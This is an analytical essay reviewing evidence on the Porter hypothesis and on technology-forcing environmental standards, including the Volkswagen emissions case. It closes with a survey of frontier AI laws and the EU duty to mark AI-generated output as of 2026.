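Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), took the first broad look at the weak version. They used data on American manufacturing industries from 1975 to 1991 to ask whether companies spend more on research after their spending on pollution control rises. In simplified form, their model is:

log(research spending) = *a* × log(value added) + *b* × log(government research funding) + *c* × log(pollution control spending in the previous year) + term for the industry + term for the year

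Value added represents the size of the industry. Heavily polluting industries tend to be low-tech, so without the term for the industry, *c* is about −0.12, and industries that spend more on pollution control appear to do less research. With the term included, the estimate is based on changes within each industry over time, and *c* is about 0.15. An industry that spent 10% more on pollution control therefore spent about 1.5% more on research the following year.

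The estimates behind this average vary widely by industry. A third of the 24 industries showed a clearly positive effect whether Jaffe and Palmer used the previous year's pollution control spending or an average of the previous five years. Fabricated metal products showed a clearly negative effect with both measures. For makers of radios and televisions, the estimate was −0.12 with one measure and −1.56 with the other. Jaffe and Palmer say they can't tell whether such differences are real.

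They also ran a similar model for patents and found no detectable effect. They thought this might be because Porter's argument is mostly about better processes, while most patents cover new products. But the result was the same in industries where more than 40% of patents were for processes.

The way the patent office classifies patents may partly explain why the results for patents differ from those for research spending. It groups patents by technology, so a digital fuel injection controller invented by GM would probably count as an electronics patent. A cleaner process built into a machine may count as the machine maker's invention or the user's. Outside suppliers did most of the work on the catalytic converter, so a count of the regulated industry's own patents can miss much of the innovation a rule induces.

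Another reason is that Jaffe and Palmer counted patents of every kind. Researchers who count only environmental patents usually find an effect. Lanjouw and Mody, for example, found that these patents increased one to two years after compliance costs rose. Ambec and colleagues list several later studies with similar results.

Jaffe and Palmer's data cover spending to control pollution from factories but not from products. The data exclude what carmakers spent to meet the 1970 emission limits, so the result doesn't reflect the best-known technology-forcing rule.

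### Extra research or displaced research?

A company can produce more environmental patents without inventing more overall by moving researchers from other projects. Kneller and Manderson (2010) found signs of this in British manufacturing between 2000 and 2006. Companies under more pressure to cut pollution spent more on environmental research, but their total research spending did not increase. Kneller and Manderson conclude that the environmental work may have crowded out research that would have been more productive.

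Ambec and colleagues cite work by Gray and Shadbegian on American paper mills, where strict air and water rules tended to divert investment in equipment from production to pollution control.

Jaffe and Palmer's result is more favourable to regulation, because they counted all company-funded research, and the total rose. But they caution that other industries may have done less research as a result.

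### The European carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System (ETS) allows a better comparison, because it regulates some firms but not other, very similar ones. It began in 2005 with more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 24 countries. To limit administrative costs, the EU included only installations above a certain size, so a firm with several small plants may be exempt even if it is as large as a regulated firm with one large plant.

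Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, matched regulated firms with unregulated ones that had similar resources and had patented at a similar rate before 2005. They compared how much each group's patenting changed over the system's first five years. This controls for anything that affected both groups equally, such as fuel prices. The European Patent Office labels patents for low-carbon technologies, so they could count these separately.

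| Group | Estimated effect of the ETS on low-carbon patents |
|---|---|
| 3,428 regulated firms with a suitable match | 36.2% more |
| All of the roughly 5,500 regulated firms in the data | 9.1% more |
| All applicants to the European Patent Office | Less than 1% more |

Low-carbon patenting in Europe surged after 2005, but Calel and Dechezleprêtre attribute only 2% of the surge to the ETS. Regulated firms responded strongly to the scheme, but they account for only a small share of patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no sign that these firms had neglected other technologies, and the firms' patenting in those technologies also rose very slightly.

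The small overall effect isn't surprising given how cheap permits were. The carbon price averaged about €10 a tonne from 2005 to 2009 and was often close to zero. Calel and Dechezleprêtre used an earlier estimate by Popp of how patenting responds to energy prices to calculate that such a price would raise the share of energy-saving patents by less than 2%.

Calel and Dechezleprêtre also examined 12,000 companies that seemed likely to sell low-carbon technology to regulated firms or to buy it, and found no clear effect on their patenting. The test is only indicative, because the two researchers had to infer which companies those were.

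*Adopt or Innovate*, by Calel, compares about 900 British firms, half of them regulated, whose plants were close to the size thresholds for regulation. Regulated firms increased their low-carbon patenting and research spending by roughly 20–30%. That amounts to 100–150 extra patents and £350–450 million of extra research between 2005 and 2012. Calel found no sign that these firms had adopted existing low-carbon equipment on a substantial scale.

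Earlier trading programs led firms to adopt existing technology rather than develop new technology. When the EPA let refiners trade rights to put lead in petrol, they installed a process that already existed, and its cost didn't fall much. Calel thinks the European market differed because carbon dioxide was a fairly new concern, so firms had fewer mature technologies to adopt.

Few firms patent low-carbon technology, so the British estimates are imprecise, and some of them shrink towards zero when Calel changes the model. He calls them "more suggestive than definitive". The European and British studies also share an author and much of their method, so the British study is only partly independent confirmation of the European one. *Carbon Pricing and Cross-Border Innovation Spillovers* (2026) cites more sceptical outside reviews by Johan Lilliestam and colleagues, who found few effects on innovation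 in the existing literature, and weak ones at best.

### Do flexible rules induce more innovation?

Jaffe and Palmer couldn't test the narrow version, because almost all American environmental rules at the time prescribed processes as well as goals. Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, used a survey of managers at industrial facilities in seven countries. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, reports that they found performance standards made a facility more likely to have a budget for environmental research, but that neither environmental taxes nor technology-based standards had a significant effect.

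This result supports Porter's advice to set a goal and leave the method open, but not the common view that a price works better than a limit. Herzer points out two weaknesses in the survey. It recorded how important managers thought each kind of rule was, which may differ from how strict the rule was, and it recorded whether a facility had a research budget but not how large the budget was.

Later studies mostly use an OECD index that scores market-based and non-market environmental policies separately. Comparing the two scores doesn't quite test the narrow version of the hypothesis, because the non-market score covers both limits that let firms choose their method and rules that prescribe a technology. If market-based policies do better, flexibility may not be the reason.

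Herzer describes four studies that relate the OECD scores to environmental patents, and their results conflict. Fabrizi, Guarini and Meliciani (2018) found more patents where market-based policies were stricter, but mostly no effect from non-market policies. Hassan and Rousselière (2022) and D. Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the reverse. Prokop and colleagues (2023) found more patents under stricter non-market policies and fewer under stricter market-based ones.

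Herzer blames the index, whose 2014 edition counted guaranteed prices for renewable electricity in the market-based score and government funding for clean energy research in the non-market score. A country that funded a lot of research would therefore seem to have strict non-market rules, and the research could lead to patents even if those rules had no effect. The patent counts also included applications from public institutions, which emission rules don't regulate.

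A revised index from 2022 moves both kinds of support into a third score. Herzer related all three scores to what private companies spent on environmental research in 14 countries between 1990 and 2015:

log(environmental research) = *a* × market score + *b* × non-market score + *c* × technology support score + controls + term for the country + term for the year

The estimate of *a* is 0.325, so each extra point on the 0-to-6 market-based score goes with about 38% more research. The margin of error is wide, from about 8% to 77%. For non-market rules, the estimate is −0.044, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern persists when Herzer leaves out the controls, adds more of them or uses a shorter period.

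However, the sample has only 176 observations, with very few for some countries. It includes Slovenia and South Africa but not the United States, Germany or Japan, where companies do much of the world's industrial research. Herzer also changed the index, the measure of innovation and the countries at once. His criticism of the earlier studies is convincing, but his results can't show which of these changes reversed their findings.

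Flexibility may also matter apart from the choice between markets and standards. Ambec and colleagues cite work by Johnstone and colleagues, who used a World Economic Forum survey to measure how stable and flexible each country's environmental policy was. Both qualities affected innovation beyond the effect of strictness. However, sulfur dioxide patents fell under trading, which is evidence against a benefit from flexibility.

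### Productivity in refineries and factories

The strong version is harder to test because researchers rarely see what a company would have earned without a rule. Many of them measure productivity instead, which is how much a plant produces for a given amount of labor, equipment and materials combined.

The best-known evidence for the Porter hypothesis comes from oil refineries around Los Angeles, which faced some of the strictest air quality rules in the United States. Berman and Bui (2001), in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, compared them with refineries elsewhere. In an earlier draft covering 1979 to 1992, they estimated that each regulation cost a plant an average of $3 million when it took effect and another $5 million when it became stricter. Yet between 1987 and 1992, productivity rose sharply at the Los Angeles refineries while it fell in other regions.

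Berman and Bui conclude that the usual measures may greatly overstate the cost of regulation, because equipment that cuts pollution may also make a plant more productive. But they studied one industry in one region, so something else particular to Los Angeles could have contributed to the rise in productivity.

*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, by Greenstone, List and Syverson, covers American manufacturing as a whole from 1972 to 1993. It finds that stricter air quality rules were associated with a productivity loss of about 2.6% among polluting plants that stayed open.

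They then corrected for two problems that hide part of the loss. First, a rule can raise prices. If a plant makes 3% less from the same inputs but charges 3% more for its product, its sales in dollars are almost unchanged. Second, plants that close drop out of the data, and the rule may have hurt those plants most. With these corrections, the loss was 4.8%. They put the cost at roughly $21 billion a year, or about 8.8% of manufacturing profits in the period.

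The loss varies by pollutant. Ozone rules had particularly large negative effects, but carbon monoxide rules appear to have raised measured productivity, especially at refineries. That fits the finding of Berman and Bui, who measured physical quantities instead of sales, so higher prices can't explain their result. Refineries may therefore be a real exception.

Even for refineries, the evidence is mixed. *Environmental Regulation, Abatement, and Productivity*, a 2013 US Census Bureau working paper, compares each plant with the best-performing ones. It concludes that pollution control substantially reduced productivity at American refineries and paper mills between 1974 and 2000, though the losses slowly shrank. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Los Angeles finding, because refineries there could have improved faster than their rivals and still produced less than they would have with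 no pollution to control.

Many older studies also looked for productivity gains in the same year as the rule, when a company has paid for new equipment but hasn't yet learned to use it well. Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse (2008) allowed for a delay of three or four years in a study of manufacturing in Quebec. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Quebec study found modest long-run productivity gains in less polluting industries but losses in more polluting ones. This fits poorly with Porter's argument, since companies that pollute more should have more waste to eliminate.

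Fabrizi and colleagues studied OECD countries from 1990 to 2020 and report support for both the weak and the strong version of the hypothesis. They found that stricter policy increased innovation and exports, especially in countries that pollute more. But a country can export more without its companies recovering what they spent on complying, so the export result supports a looser claim than the strong version.

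Mansouri and Tounsi, in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (2026), found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in 30 developed countries but had little effect in 18 developing ones. To separate cause from effect, they predicted each country's taxes from its past carbon dioxide emissions and from women's political power. This method works only if those factors affect productivity through taxes alone. Past emissions probably don't meet that condition, because they also reflect how much heavy industry a country has.

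### What the reviews found

Cohen and Tubb (2018) reviewed 103 articles published between 1982 and 2015. According to *How Can Environmental Regulation Impact Markets and Trade Patterns?*, a briefing by staff of the US International Trade Commission (Farber, Downing and Taylor, 2021), the review found an ambiguous relationship between regulation and productivity or competitiveness. Among 17 studies with statistically significant results, flexible rules were more likely than command-and-control rules to have positive effects. The briefing isn't entirely reliable, because it wrongly says that Jaffe and Palmer found no significant positive link between regulation and research spending.

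*Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) reviewed the 84 most cited papers from 2016 to 2022. Researchers tested and confirmed the weak version most often, and they rejected the strong and narrow versions much more often than the weak one. Counting results this way gives careful and poor studies equal weight, and it doesn't measure the size of an effect.

In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined estimates from 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation had a positive effect on green innovation overall. They set out to explain why earlier studies had produced mixed results, and found that results varied with the type of country and with whether researchers studied firms, industries or larger units. The study therefore does not show that regulation consistently drives innovation.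 They use the word "consistency" when comparing kinds of rules, and command-and-control regulation scored highest. They looked only at green innovation, so an increase could have come at the expense of other research.

The narrow version of the Porter hypothesis holds that flexible regulation encourages more innovation than prescriptive rules do. Zhang and colleagues say that their results confirm it because flexible regulation "could foster innovation", but that doesn't show that flexible regulation works better than prescriptive rules. If command-and-control regulation was the most effective kind, their results count against the narrow version, at least where those rules prescribed a method. As with the OECD index, the command-and-control category can also include limits that leave the method open.

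### How reliable are the measures?

Jaffe and Palmer warn that spending on pollution control is a poor measure of how strict a rule is. A company may spend a lot because the rule is strict or because the company responded badly. A rule so severe that plants close can even reduce recorded spending. The measure is also biased against Porter's hypothesis. If a company redesigns its process and no longer needs a treatment plant, its spending falls, and the rules look lax even though they worked as Porter predicted.

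They suggest using the costs that regulators predict before a rule takes effect, since these don't depend on how companies respond. They also suggest counting the pages of environmental rules that affect each industry in the *Federal Register*, where the American government publishes its regulations. Neither measure is ideal, because predictions can be badly wrong, as they were for sulfur dioxide allowances, and a short rule can be stricter than a long one.

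Patents show what kind of technology a company worked on, but companies can't patent every improvement and choose not to patent others. Power station operators who learn to run their scrubbers for less, for example, may have nothing to patent. A simple count also gives trivial and important patents equal weight. Research spending avoids some of these problems, but it measures effort, which may fail.

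Publication bias probably makes the effects look larger than they are. Researchers who find no effect may not write up their results, and journals may be less willing to publish them. Across economics, estimated effects typically shrink by about half when reviewers correct for such biases. Lah and Kotnik's decision to review only highly cited papers could add to the bias if surprising results attract more citations. The bias can't be overwhelming, though, since many of those papers rejected the strong version of the hypothesis.

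Lah and Kotnik report that most recent publications come from Asia, and many of them study Chinese companies. He and colleagues (2020), for example, found that environmental regulation tended to reduce the profits of Chinese manufacturers. According to a summary of that study by Fabrizi and colleagues, better protection of property rights softened the effect, by an amount that depended on who owned the company and how developed its region was. Results like these may not apply to companies in Europe or the United States, where ownership and enforcement are different. An average over all countries therefore becomes less informative about any one of them as the share of Chinese studies grows.

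### How well does each version hold up?

The weak version is well supported for environmental technology. Studies of compliance costs, the European carbon market and the ozone treaty all support it, although they measure strictness differently and have different weaknesses. The increase in innovation is usually modest, with the ozone treaty as the main exception, and it is uncertain whether companies innovate more overall. Research spending rose slightly as American industries spent more on compliance, which is evidence against the broad claim that regulation generally freezes technology. It doesn't show whether any particular rule kept an old technique in use.

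The narrow version of the Porter hypothesis is unproven. Tests of it have produced conflicting results, and most compare market-based policies with standards instead of comparing rules that leave the method open with rules that prescribe it. Lanoie and colleagues made the second comparison and found results that favour performance standards, but they relied on managers' reports about their own facilities.

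The strong version is poorly supported as a general claim. Greenstone and colleagues' estimate is the most important evidence against it, because it covers so many plants and corrects for errors that would hide part of the cost. Regulation may well have paid for itself at some refineries, and further studies that allow several years for companies to adapt might find other cases. A government that sets a strict standard should still expect most of the companies it regulates to bear a net cost.

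## Why do some standards force innovation while others freeze it?

Most companies lose money by complying with a strict standard, so they would like the government to relax it. When the standard depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, they can bring this about by not developing the technology. If no carmaker has a working device at the deadline, the government has to either shut down the industry or relax the standard, and the carmakers can guess that it will relax the standard.

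### When it pays to fail together

In an invented example, two carmakers face a new standard. Each can comply if it spends $60 million on research. A firm that can't comply pays a $200 million penalty if the government enforces the standard. The government will enforce it if either firm succeeds, because it then knows compliance is possible. If neither firm does the research, the probability of enforcement is only 0.2, so each firm expects to pay 0.2 × $200 million = $40 million.

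| Cost to a firm ($ million) | Rival does the research | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does the research | 60 | 60 |
| Firm holds back | 200 | 40 |

Each firm does best by copying the other. If both do the research, neither gains by dropping out, because a firm that did so would pay 200 instead of 60. If both hold back, neither gains by starting research, because a firm that did so would pay 60 instead of 40. Both firms prefer the second outcome, in which nobody develops the technology.

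The government can rule out this outcome by making enforcement more likely. If the probability is above 0.3, holding back costs a firm more than $60 million even if its rival does the same. A penalty above $300 million would also work in theory, but a government may be even less willing to impose one that large on a whole industry.

Holding back is also risky. A firm gains by holding back only if it is at least 87.5% sure that its rival will too. With nine rivals acting independently, it would have to be about 98.5% sure of each one. So firms in a large industry will find it hard to hold back together unless they coordinate.

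One firm's success in meeting a standard makes enforcement certain only if the government learns of it. American carmakers had studied emissions jointly since 1955, but from 1969 a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) barred them from sharing research on emission controls. The drawback, according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, was that nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. The EPA had to find out through its own assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975.

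An outside supplier with a working device removes the bad outcome. The supplier earns nothing unless the government enforces the standard, so it has a strong incentive to show that the device works. Enforcement is then certain, and holding back costs a carmaker $200 million whatever its rival does. The carmaker will do the research or buy the device, whichever is cheaper. Engelhard was roughly this kind of supplier in 1972. But the example works only if the government enforces a standard it knows carmakers can meet, and it may not. The Department of Transportation suspended the airbag rule even though Eaton had airbag sensors to sell.

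### Why governments back down

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) analyses a game in which the car industry decides jointly how much research to do. According to Puller's summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), the industry does too little if the regulator can't commit to a standard and doesn't know what the industry is capable of.

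Commitment is difficult because enforcing a standard on an unprepared industry can be bad for everyone. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, uses the example of fuel economy. A carmaker can meet the standard cheaply by investing years ahead, or expensively at the last minute by restricting which cars it sells. If it hasn't invested, a government that weighs all the costs would rather relax the standard. In Kleit's model it settles on:

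relaxed standard = what the firm has already achieved + a fixed amount of last-minute improvement

Anything the firm achieves early raises the standard by the same amount. The firm would pay for the early work and still have just as much left to do, so it does no early work.

Kleit points out that this prediction is apparently wrong, since carmakers did eventually fit pollution controls. He suggests that firms can't be sure the president will manage to overrule the regulatory agency. The agency wants to enforce, because it answers to a committee of Congress whose members often supported the standard in the first place. In the last round of the model, a firm makes this share of the ideal early investment:

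share = (1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Here *p* is the probability that the government relaxes the standard, *a* sets the cost of early improvements, and *b* sets the cost of last-minute ones. If *b* is three times *a*, a firm that sees a 50% chance of relief still makes 80% of the ideal investment, and one that sees an 80% chance makes half. So firms can still invest substantially when enforcement is uncertain, as long as being caught unprepared would be expensive.

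Relief also affects the next standard. In Kleit's model, once the president has intervened, firms know that he can, and they make no early investment in the next round. A government that plans further standards may therefore refuse relief even when granting it would be sensible in that case. The timing of relief matters too. When carmakers asked for lower fuel economy standards in 1984 and 1985, the government agreed only as the model years in question began, so the companies couldn't count on relief until then.

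A deadline that depends on whether firms are ready gives them a reason to delay, as Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995) note in *Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*. If the date is fixed, a government that cares about its industry will want to postpone it when the industry isn't ready. In their model, the government keeps the firm uncertain by making the threat of a stricter standard just likely enough that research is worthwhile. The more the government values having a successful domestic firm, the less research the firm does. They write that governments "are taken hostage" when they show such concern too openly.

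Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, threatened to make carmakers take back the 2 million cars that Germans scrapped each year. In response, the companies hurried to set up systems for dismantling them. Töpfer had set 1993 as the date for tougher rules, but they were delayed.

Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, show that firms may hold back investment to make the government drop a rule, and that tradable permits can prevent this where an emissions tax may not. One likely reason is that a firm that invests can sell its spare permits to firms that didn't, so it wants the program to go ahead. Gersbach and Glazer add that permits can have this effect even if nobody trades them and their price is low. Little trading and low prices therefore don't prove that the policy failed, though in the sulfur dioxide market cheap western coal is a simpler explanation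 for the low prices.

### Success can bring a tighter rule

Success can also lead the regulator to tighten the standard, as under a "best available" rule. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné compare it to prisoners of war learning not to work hard at first, because the camp authorities would respond by increasing their workload.

Suppose that in the two-firm example a success leads to a tighter rule that costs each complying firm another $50 million. A firm that does the research then pays $110 million in total. It is still stable for both firms to do the research, since dropping out would cost a firm at least $200 million. But to rule out the outcome where both hold back, the government has to enforce with a probability above 0.55 instead of 0.3.

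Puller argues that competition can offset the ratchet effect. A firm that is good at complying may want a tighter rule, because the rule would hurt its rivals more. In his model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research, and the regulator then adjusts the standard to what they have achieved. He calculates the results for a monopoly and for two competing firms.

| | Cut in pollution per unit | Research (index) | Share of possible benefit achieved |
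|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, regulator commits | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly, regulator can't commit | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, regulator commits | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, regulator can't commit | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

Without commitment, the monopolist does no research, but the two competitors do almost as much as they would under a fixed standard. This result depends on each firm keeping its discoveries to itself, and neither does any research when its rival can use 80% or more of what it discovers. Puller doesn't claim that his figures apply to any real industry, and he warns that they are sensitive to the assumptions.

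Some companies have behaved as he describes. Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency standards. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for CFCs, while smaller producers were far behind.

The oil company Unocal shows the risk in relying on this motive. In June 1991 it told the California Air Resources Board that refiners could make petrol burn more cleanly at fairly low cost, but didn't mention that it had applied for a patent. In November the board adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent application, and Unocal later amended the application to match the standard more closely. Other refiners sued to overturn the patent, but the courts let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from those that infringed it. Unocal had reason both to do useful research and to tie the standard to its own product.

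### How the cases compare

The table lists several things to look for in the historical cases, based on the games, and adds two questions that the games leave out: whether regulators could measure the result and whether the industry later got stuck with one technique.

| Case | Could regulators measure the result? | Was enforcement credible? | Independent suppliers | Safety valve | Schedule of revision | Later lock-in |
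|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1970 | Yes, in a laboratory | Fairly, despite delays | Several, with working devices | One-year suspension, with interim limits | Irregular, by Congress | One device, which kept improving |
| Airbags, 1970 | Not until NHTSA specified a better dummy | No | Some, but they needed carmakers' cooperation | Suspension, with no interim requirement | Changed with each administration | Little sign of it |
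| California electric cars, 1990 | Yes | Weak | Battery makers, mainly serving electronics | Repeated cuts to the quota | Frequent, mostly downwards | Little sign of it |
| Cellulosic fuel, 2007 | Yes | Weak once forecasts fell short | Yes, but without a commercial process | Quota cut to match forecast output | Yearly | Too little output to judge |
| Fuel economy, 1975 | Only partly | Small fines | Not essential | Fines and credits | Car standard flat for two decades | Technology improved, but for power |
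| CFCs, 1987 | Yes, through production and trade | Strong, with trade restrictions | Many newcomers | Exemptions for single uses | Regular reviews | HFCs, until governments limited them |
| Sulfur dioxide, 1971 and 1979 | Yes | Strong for new plants only | One, rising to sixteen | Old plants mostly exempt | About once a decade | Old plants stayed open |

Every case has some safety valve, so a valve alone doesn't explain failure. The requirements on firms while the valve was in use matter more, and these differed between the interim limits for car emissions and the suspension of the airbag rule.

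The lock-in column offers little support for the claim that strict limits freeze technology. Carmakers have used catalytic converters for half a century, but Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues calculate in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (2022) that new American vehicles emit over 99% less pollution per mile than new vehicles did when standards began in 1967. Tighter limits gave engineers a reason to keep improving the controls. Lee and colleagues link the 1994 limits to better control of exhaust temperature and to onboard systems for diagnosing faults.

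Carmakers sometimes accept a stricter limit in return for predictability. In the 1990s the EPA offered them a voluntary program with stricter limits than the national ones. They agreed because the agency promised stable rules and brought the national and California standards closer together.

### Volkswagen and the test

Even a credible standard achieves little if firms can pass the test without meeting the standard on the road. From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving.

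Diesel engines run lean, so a three-way converter can't remove their nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen used two other systems. One traps nitrogen oxides and burns extra fuel to clear them, and the other sprays a urea solution into the exhaust. Running them fully uses more fuel or empties the urea tank sooner. The company avoided this with a defeat device, software that ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down otherwise. In a laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software detected these conditions by checking the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

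Official testing had missed the device for years. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable analysers. The council hoped to show European governments that diesels built for the strict American emissions limits were clean. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, but the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it, so a diesel could comply if its maker accepted the cost.

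The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but the California board retested some of them and found that their emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models, the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

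Regulators had seen this before, in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled with the American government over software that let nitrogen oxides rise during steady motorway driving. The settlements led to road tests for trucks, but regulators kept approving cars based on laboratory tests.

In September 2017 the European Union began to require new car models to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Traffic, hills and weather differ from trip to trip, so software can't recognise the road test by a fixed pattern, as it could the laboratory test. At first cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, but the EU later reduced this allowance. Roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from newer diesels. Carmakers can still tune engines to the range of temperatures and driving styles that the road test allows,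 but that range covers far more ordinary driving than the laboratory test did.

### Are the famous cases typical?

People are more likely to write about regulations that led to something remarkable, which can make forcing look more successful than it is. Suppose governments set 40 technology-forcing standards and 10 work. If historians write about 8 of the successes and 6 of the 30 failures, a reader will find 14 cases with a success rate of 57%, when the true rate is 25%.

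A list of adopted standards would also leave out failures that never became standards, such as the EPA's abandoned 1980 proposal to limit the remaining uses of CFCs.

The bias could also run the other way. Airbags and California's electric cars are well known because they caused long public fights, while historians may overlook a standard that an industry meets quietly. Nobody appears to have listed every forcing standard under even one major law and counted how many succeeded, so the success rate is unknown.

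Regulators also choose problems they expect to be solvable. Engineers already knew about catalysts, and chemists already knew about the likely replacements for CFCs. Even a complete list of standards would therefore probably make forcing look more effective than it would be on problems picked at random.

The seven cases in the table are also too alike to count as seven separate tests. Four concern the car industry, and six are American. The table has almost as many columns as cases, so a pattern could easily fit all of them by chance.

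### Which conditions have support?

Credible enforcement has the broadest support. Theory predicts that it matters, the same carmakers responded differently to the emission and airbag rules, and California's retreats are consistent with this. The narrower advice to keep an interim limit in force during a delay rests on one case, the catalytic converter, contrasted with airbags.

Independent suppliers mattered for converters, scrubbers and substitutes for CFCs. But enforcement partly creates these suppliers, since most scrubber makers entered the business after the government had created a market. Suppliers also can't help if they have no workable process, as happened with cellulosic fuel.

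The case for measuring results in actual use comes from failures, including Volkswagen, the truck engines and the European carbon dioxide test. Good measurement prevents cheating, but it doesn't produce inventions, as the example of cellulosic fuel shows.

The technology also has to be within reach, as catalytic converters and CFC substitutes were and the batteries of the 1990s and cellulosic fuel were not. This is much easier to judge afterwards. California's regulators, for example, misjudged how close electric cars were after seeing GM's prototype.

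*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) recommends that regulators set ambitious aims, let firms choose the method, ensure that firms have a credible path to an alternative, and learn as technology changes. The paper was written for a think tank whose supporters include Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators. The failures of cellulosic fuel and early electric cars support the advice about a credible path. The evidence for leaving the method open is weaker, because studies of flexible rules conflict.

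Regular expert reviews, exemptions for individual uses and trade restrictions come almost entirely from the ozone treaty. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest came to support the phase-out, so these measures might work less well in an industry whose leading firms all want the rule to fail.

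## Has any AI or digital rule forced new technology so far?

In most historical cases, regulators could state the result they wanted as a number, such as grams of pollutant per mile. The AI laws enacted by late 2026 set no such number for safety. They mostly require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to describe and publish how they manage risk. A European rule on marking AI output comes closer to technology forcing, but it requires only what existing technology can do.

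### What the frontier AI laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. All nine share four elements. Developers adopt a safety framework, a document setting out the risks and how they plan to handle them, and publish it, often with parts removed. They also assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take measures to reduce the risks. The table shows how the enacted laws build on these elements, and includes a later voluntary agreement.

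| Rule | Legally binding? | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Yes, with a voluntary code on how to comply | Reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale manipulation |
| California SB 53 | Yes | The four elements; disclose whether outsiders evaluated the model |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | The same, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | The four elements, with mandatory outside evaluation |
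| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Nothing by law |

The state laws regulate process and disclosure, and Illinois also requires an outside check. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required a "kill switch" to shut a model down completely, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Earlier drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the final texts made it optional.

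The US government briefly considered a stronger rule. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then said the administration was studying an order that would allow such models to be released only after they had been "proven safe". That requirement could have forced new technology, depending on what counted as proof. The order issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

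According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June the administration also effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The paper is from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* complains that the government blocks releases on unspecified criteria. A company that can't release its product has a strong reason to satisfy the government, but its engineers don't know what to aim for if the criteria aren't stated. The company may decide that lobbying is a better use of its money than research.

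### Does any law require safety measures to be adequate?

ARI claims that no law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. On CSIS's account, this seems right for the three state laws. A developer has to look for risks and plan measures against them, but it largely decides how much is enough. Mandatory evaluation in Illinois gives outsiders a chance to find weaknesses. But checking whether a company's framework is good enough, rather than just whether the company follows it, requires a minimum standard.

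The claim is too sweeping for the EU. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) refer to an obligation under Article 55 of the AI Act to mitigate systemic risks. That duty concerns the risks themselves, so a developer can't meet it just by publishing a document. A developer also can't avoid it by refusing to sign the voluntary code. When Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, the European Commission (2025) noted that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

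But a duty to mitigate risk doesn't define how far the risk has to fall. Until a regulator or court decides that, developers can't tell whether the duty requires anything they are unable to do.

ARI also says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years. ARI is arguing for a position, but companies do have a clear incentive to do this. A company that writes its own standard also controls the safety valve, because it can loosen the standard if it proves expensive.

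These laws are also unlikely to freeze safety techniques, because they leave the choice of method to the developer.

### The duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that people can later detect that it is artificial. The marking techniques must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account costs and the state of the art.

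The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains the four adjectives. A technique is effective if people can get a detection result and understand it, and reliable if the detector rarely makes mistakes. It is robust if the mark survives changes to the content, such as cropping, and interoperable if detection works across different companies' systems.

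The duty falls on the maker of the system even when the user has no obligations. For example, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who puts deepfakes on a personal Christmas card doesn't have to label them, but the company that provided the tool has to mark them. The duty also covers open-source systems.

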